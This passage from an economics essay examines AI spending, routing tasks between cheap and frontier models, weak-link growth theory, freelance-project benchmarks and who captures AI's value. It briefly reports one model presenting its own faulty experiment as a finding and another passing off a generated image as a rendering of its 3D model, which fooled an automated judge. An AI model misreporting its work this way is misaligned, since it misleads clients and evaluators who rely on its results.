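In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they spent less than at their summer peak. Customer service teams' share grew fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects these teams to choose fast, cheap models, because answering routine questions rarely requires the best one.

The cost of a mistake helps to explain the difference. A buyer should choose the better model if

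extra price per task < reduction in failure rate × cost of a failure

An engineer would charge about $240 for a two-hour software task, and the median successful run of GPT-5 on such a task cost $1.29. If a better model fails one percentage point less often and an engineer has to redo each failure, the better model saves an average of $2.40 per task. A buyer could pay nearly three times as much for the run and still gain. If a failed customer service answer costs $2 to fix, the same improvement is worth two cents per answer.

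Most companies have both kinds of work. A company might spend $1 on each of 100 tasks with Sol, even though 80 of them are easy enough for Luna. Luna's tokens cost a twenty-fifth as much, so each easy task would cost 4 cents if Luna used the same number of tokens.

| | Everything on Sol | Easy tasks on Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of 80 easy tasks | $80 | $3.20 |
| Cost of 20 hard tasks | $20 | $20 |
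| Total | $100 | $23.20 |
| Sol's share of tasks | 100% | 20% |
| Sol's share of spending | 100% | 86% |

The company's bill falls by 77% and its use of the frontier model falls by 80%, but it still pays full price for Sol on every task that needs it. Ramp's figures fit this pattern quite well, since frontier models processed less than half the tokens in September but accounted for more than two thirds of the spending. If the frontier models' share of usage falls, that may mean only that companies have stopped using expensive models for easy work.

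Sorting tasks this way has its own costs, because somebody has to decide which are easy. In the example, moving a task to Luna saves 96 cents. If a failure costs $24 to fix, that saving disappears once Luna fails four percentage points more often than Sol. A company that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones may reasonably keep using the better model for everything, and many firms in the Azure data may have been in that position in 2025.

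Revenue from easy tasks used to help developers pay for their next model. Once customers move those tasks elsewhere, developers have to earn more from each hard task or spread their costs over more hard tasks. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge businesses for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI could then choose the cheapest model that does the job and keep the savings.

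Large firms tend to keep the money they save, while growing firms with products built around AI tend to use more tokens, according to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), which reports on OpenRouter's November study. So the effect of further price cuts on total spending will depend partly on which kind of firm makes up more of the market.

### Why the slower seat has not won

Airlines chose cheaper flights over faster ones, and since Concorde retired in 2003, every airline passenger has flown below the speed of sound. Frontier AI models, by contrast, accounted for more than two thirds of AI spending among businesses using Ramp in October 2026. By spending, they are closer to being the main product than a luxury for a few.

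An airline passenger also had to buy the whole crossing at one speed, whereas a company can use an expensive model for one task in twenty and a cheaper one for the rest. The best model can therefore remain commercially viable with a small share of the work, provided that work is valuable enough.

Cheap AI models have also improved far more than the speed of cheaper flights did. Passengers who switched from Concorde to a 747 flew at the same slower speed for decades. A company that switches from Sol to Luna gets a model that can match the exam scores of o3, one of the best models of early 2025. Even if every customer bought only cheap models, those models could keep improving for some time, but further gains would eventually depend on someone building a better frontier model for them to learn from.

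The money for the best model comes from few customers. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend over 600 times as much. According to Kharazian, most of these top spenders are venture-funded technology, finance and technical service companies, and their spending tends to rise and fall together. If investors stopped funding them, sales of the best models could drop sharply even if the models were still worth their price.

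## Does the value of more capability level off?

The value of a better AI model usually levels off on any single task, much as extra speed is worth less on a flight that is already short. Across all paid work, value may keep rising for much longer, because a more capable model can take on tasks that earlier models could not do. AI meets one of the two conditions for a lasting plateau only if new tasks no longer add enough value to offset the leveling off on old ones.

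### Tasks with a passing standard

Further improvement in AI models already hardly matters for one routine task at Epoch AI, making basic charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. They left out basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A model has to make usable charts to be worth anything for this task, but making them slightly better than acceptable adds little value.

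On the other tasks, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, which Hong and colleagues count as failure. An employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong tested them in November.

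Suppose a model does 65% of a ten-hour task instantly. A person then spends two hours finding its mistakes and three and a half hours doing the rest, so the task takes 5.5 hours. A better model that does 75% saves one more hour. A model that does the whole task so reliably that nobody has to check its work saves all 5.5 hours. Most of the value therefore comes as models approach that level of reliability, and once a model has passed it, there is almost nothing left to gain.

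Models already do many everyday tasks well enough that more capability adds little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that for most purposes Fable 5.2 will not be noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. But the standard a model has to meet differs enormously between tasks, so the total value of AI can keep rising as long as somebody would pay for work that no model can yet do. If all tasks had the same standard, that value would jump once and then stay flat.

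### Why one slow step limits the rest

Most tasks are useful only in combination with others. Some economists call the theory of weak links the O-ring theory, after the single seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The simplest version of the theory uses the harmonic average. Suppose a job consists of several tasks that all have to happen, one after another. If task 1 takes a share s₁ of the time and becomes p₁ times as fast, it now takes s₁/p₁, and so on for the others. Then

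output = 1 / (s₁/p₁ + s₂/p₂ + …)

where output starts at 1. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up some of the tasks and leaves the others alone.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If half of the work took no time at all, output would only double, because the other half would still take as long as before. Most of that gain would come from the first tenfold speedup. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where writing a hundred times faster may only double total output.

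The same arithmetic applies to air travel. The London passenger spends four of the journey's 10.2 hours on the ground, so even an instant flight would make the whole trip only about 2.6 times as fast.

Computers have followed this pattern for half a century. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Workers have not become 100 million times as productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

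### What unlimited office work would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much larger the economy would be if AI could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is ½, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same results as the harmonic average. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes the weak links more restrictive. The table applies their formula to several shares.

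| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (work done on a computer) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add only 1% or 2% to output. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, even an infinite amount of this work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth.

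That result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, the same automation more than triples output, and if it is 1, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, how easily capital can replace labour, but nobody has measured σ for tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

The calculation also assumes that the workers and other resources AI replaces, a third of the economy's total, stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the output of those tasks would grow by half and total output by nearly 80%. In practice, programmers need time to retrain as nurses or electricians, and the supply of buildings and machines doesn't grow just because more people want to use them. The long-run gain should therefore lie between a fifth and four fifths.

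### Taking on new tasks

In the first table, the gains shrink from left to right, as AI does the same tasks faster, and grow from top to bottom, as it does more of the work. Extra speed soon adds little, but extending AI from 90% of the work to 99% can multiply output tenfold. Faster aircraft offered only the gains from left to right, because they sped up one step of one activity. A general AI model can also take on more of the work, because the ability to reason, write and use tools helps with many different jobs, including some of the weak links.

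Automating new tasks seems to have mattered more for past growth than improving the machines used on old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and more capital can't explain, would have been 87% lower between 1950 and 2023. The exact percentage is doubtful because they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a method they call "heroic". Still, the estimate would have to be far too high for better machines on old tasks to account for most of the growth.

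In the cost and value model, the best level of capability rises much faster if value doubles with each step of capability than if value saturates. Under the harmonic average, value doubles with each step if that step halves the share of work that AI can't do. But if people always have to do 5% of the work, value saturates, because output can never rise more than 20-fold under the harmonic average, or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3.

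Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

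Physical work may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Simulated tasks are much easier than work on a building site, but aircraft have never shown even this much ability at the other steps of a journey.

Other weak links have little to do with ability. An essay in The Gradient points out that drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace some or all of their work has existed for decades. The essay's doubts about what AI models could learn now look mistaken, but a more capable model can't change a law or make parents want a machine to teach their children. If tasks that law or preference reserves for people make up a large share of the economy,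 they could cap the value of AI however capable it becomes.

### Growth with and without people

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth in the whole economy as automation spreads. In their cautious version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In their fast version, all machines improve as quickly as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

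Later growth depends on the last few tasks. If people always have to do some of them, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task, growth has no limit in the model, and in the fast version income becomes infinite before 2060. A real economy would run into physical limits first, but nothing in the model stops the acceleration. In the cautious version, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from steady growth today which one lies ahead.

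Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined explosive growth in 2023, and Jones and Tonetti cite them among several researchers who think AI could cause it by automating both research and the production of goods. The reason is that an economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise and train more workers. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, society invests 20% of output and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery then grows by

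0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3% a year. If research makes each machine twice as productive, the growth rate rises to 11%, and after another doubling it is 27%. With no human step left to hold production back, better machines raise the growth rate itself.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the last weak links will disappear. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does. The fastest scenario in the version of Jones's paper that the post discusses reaches 13%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave many years in which weak links still mattered.

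The price of AI has been falling much faster than the fast version assumes for machines in general. Even at Zhu's slow estimate, a fall of 40% a year, the same money buys about 67% more AI each year. But in the simulation every machine has to improve, including lorries, ovens and cranes, and cheaper tokens do little to improve those.

### What completed work is worth

Growth models rely on guesses about which tasks AI can do. The Remote Labor Index tests this directly on projects that clients bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges count an AI's result as a success only if it is at least as good as the one the professional delivered. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the 240 projects were worth more than $144,000, or about $600 each, and that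 a typical one took a person 11.5 hours.

The last column of the table multiplies the success rate by $600, which assumes that the projects AI completes are worth as much as the ones it doesn't. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic, as reported by Hinchcliffe.

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Average value per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model when the index began | 2.5% | $15 |
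| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | $25 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 |

The value of an attempt rose more than 16-fold in about a year, and the latest increase was larger than all the earlier ones combined. A weak link can reduce the value of the project it belongs to, but it doesn't affect other projects, since a client can buy a ring design without needing a floor plan. Each project that AI completes therefore adds its full price to the total value.

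Costs rose too. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, so Fable 5 could cost more than its average attempt was worth. Fable 5.2 is more likely to be worth its cost, because its average value is well above $150 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices it at $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5. The index can't measure this kind of growth for much longer, because a model that completed every project would be worth $600 per attempt, less than two and a half times Fable 5.2's average.

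A client also has to find out which results are good. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution, and people who can do that are expensive.

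### Do longer tasks replace more wages?

An engineer who charges $120 an hour costs $240 for a two-hour task and $4,800 for a forty-hour one. If a model is worth the wages it replaces, doubling its time horizon doubles the value of the longest task it can do.

This overstates the gain when a company can divide the long task into short ones. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon does the forty-hour project in twenty parts, and an engineer spends fifteen minutes setting up and checking each part. The supervision takes five hours and costs $600. A model that handles the whole project with an hour of supervision saves another $480, only a tenth of the project's price. The longer horizon is worth the full $4,800 only if nobody can divide the work, as when an early design choice makes sense only to someone who understands every later step.

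Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates don't fall as projects get longer. Models fail at some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but complete some digital art and code that would take a person hours. A longer time horizon in software tests may therefore add little value for a client who needs music transcribed.

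The comparison with wages understates the gain when no number of ordinary workers could do the job. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A model that fails at such work can't substitute for one that succeeds, however cheap it is.

### Staying ahead of a rival

In a contest, a buyer cares less about how good a model is than about whether it beats a rival's. Kan and colleagues include cybersecurity and quantitative trading among the fields where the best models matter most, and both are partly contests. A trading firm that reacts to news second may earn nothing from it, however good its analysis.

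Suppose two evenly matched firms compete for a profit of $10 million. If a model one step better would raise a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it is worth $1 million to that firm. If both firms buy it, their chances return to 50%, and the next step is again worth $1 million. The value of an improvement does not shrink as the firms' models improve, because it depends on the gap between the rivals rather than their existing capability. Speed in military aircraft had this kind of value, which is one reason governments paid for speeds that airlines did not want.

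Weak links hold back ordinary production, but they help attackers. Jones notes that damaging one link in a chain can cause serious losses, so an AI model that excels only at finding software flaws could still do enormous harm. Defenders therefore have a strong reason to use the best model they can get. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. That gap could matter far more to a bank than to a bakery.

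Even so, a contest can't justify unlimited spending. Two firms competing for $10 million will not together spend more than that for long. If each step in capability costs several times as much as the last, the price of a step soon exceeds $1 million unless technical progress lowers it.

The table uses the cost and value model to compare contests with the other kinds of value. Each step of capability quadruples the cost, as before. The two rows for new tasks assume that each step halves the work AI can't do, with σ at 0.3 in the first row and the harmonic average in the second.

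| What a better model does | Best level rises by, if costs fall fourfold a year | If costs fall 1.2-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improves a fixed set of tasks, closing half of the remaining gap | 0.67 steps a year | 0.09 steps a year |
| Keeps up with a rival, for a fixed sum per step | 1 | 0.13 |
| Takes on new tasks, raising output 1.35-fold | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Takes on new tasks, doubling output | 2 | 0.26 |

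New tasks can triple the pace, but the speed of cost reduction matters even more.

### What famous theorems show

AI models have recently solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence that their abilities have not stalled at the level of a good student, though something may still stop them from improving. An OpenAI model has proved a major result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

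The results are much weaker evidence about economic value. A developer can't easily charge for a theorem, since anyone can use it once it is public, and any practical use may be decades away. Mathematics is also partly a contest, since a second proof a month later gets far less credit than the first. The developer may still gain from the publicity, or use the same abilities in work that customers pay for.

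Those abilities don't transfer automatically. Lee found that when GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index with 170, it scored only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra also misread its own faulty experiment in Epoch's test of office work. Mathematics has clear problems and answers that a computer can check, whereas much paid work has neither.

The Yang–Mills proof also left people with a new bottleneck. Once a model can produce a proof of that length, the slow steps are checking that the proof answers the intended question, understanding it and choosing what to prove next. A model that wrote such proofs twice as fast would not help much with any of these steps, but one that explained them better might.

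### What shows up in company accounts

Evidence from the wider economy is weak so far. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Neither profit margins nor inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen among 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

Such a test could easily miss a real benefit because most firms still spend little on AI. The median business in Ramp's data spends about $196 per employee per year. If every dollar brought in ten dollars of extra revenue, a firm with revenue of $400,000 per worker would gain only about 0.5%, too little to distinguish from normal changes in revenue. The result is better evidence that AI has not yet transformed ordinary companies than that it lacks value in the firms that use it heavily.

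Economists' forecasts for the next few years also differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's. Hong and colleagues suggest the effect could arrive late because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person, so companies will hand over each task only when a model passes the full standard.

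### Who keeps the gain

AI can be useful even if profit margins stay flat, because competing firms can pass its benefits on to customers. If AI lets every law firm draft contracts in half the time, firms will compete for clients by charging less, and their margins may end up where they started. Competition can keep AI developers' margins flat in the same way.

Consider again an economy in which AI speeds up half of the work, and suppose competition keeps the price of each task equal to its cost. All values in the table are in dollars of constant purchasing power.

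| Speed of the automated half | Total output | Spending on the automated half | Spending on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 times as fast | $182 | $17 | $165 |
| 100 times as fast | $198 | $2 | $196 |

Society gains $98, but spending on the automated work falls from $50 to $2. Most of the money goes to the owners and workers in the weak links, who now supply what is scarce. AI developers could earn less from the whole automated half than people once earned from a small part of it, even though their models nearly doubled the economy.

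Whether AI capability faces an economic ceiling depends on how much money developers can collect. Suppose a new model would cost $10 billion to develop and would be worth $100 billion to its users. If rivals forced the price down so quickly that the developer collected only 5% of that value, it would take in $5 billion and be left with a $5 billion loss. No company would build the model knowing this, even though society would gain ten times what it cost. OpenAI describes a cycle in which better models bring wider use, and wider use brings the revenue to build better models, but this works only if OpenAI can keep enough of the value it creates.

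Developers can keep more of the value their model creates when it does something no other model can, because the price can then start close to the wage of the person who used to do the task. This gives developers a reason to look for new tasks, where most of the value to society also lies, instead of perfecting old ones.

Buyers who compete with each other could keep paying for better models even after most other buyers had stopped upgrading. For example, two trading firms might each pay $1 million for a better model and end up with the same chances of beating each other as before. The developer earns $2 million, but the public gains very little, since most of what one firm wins the other loses.
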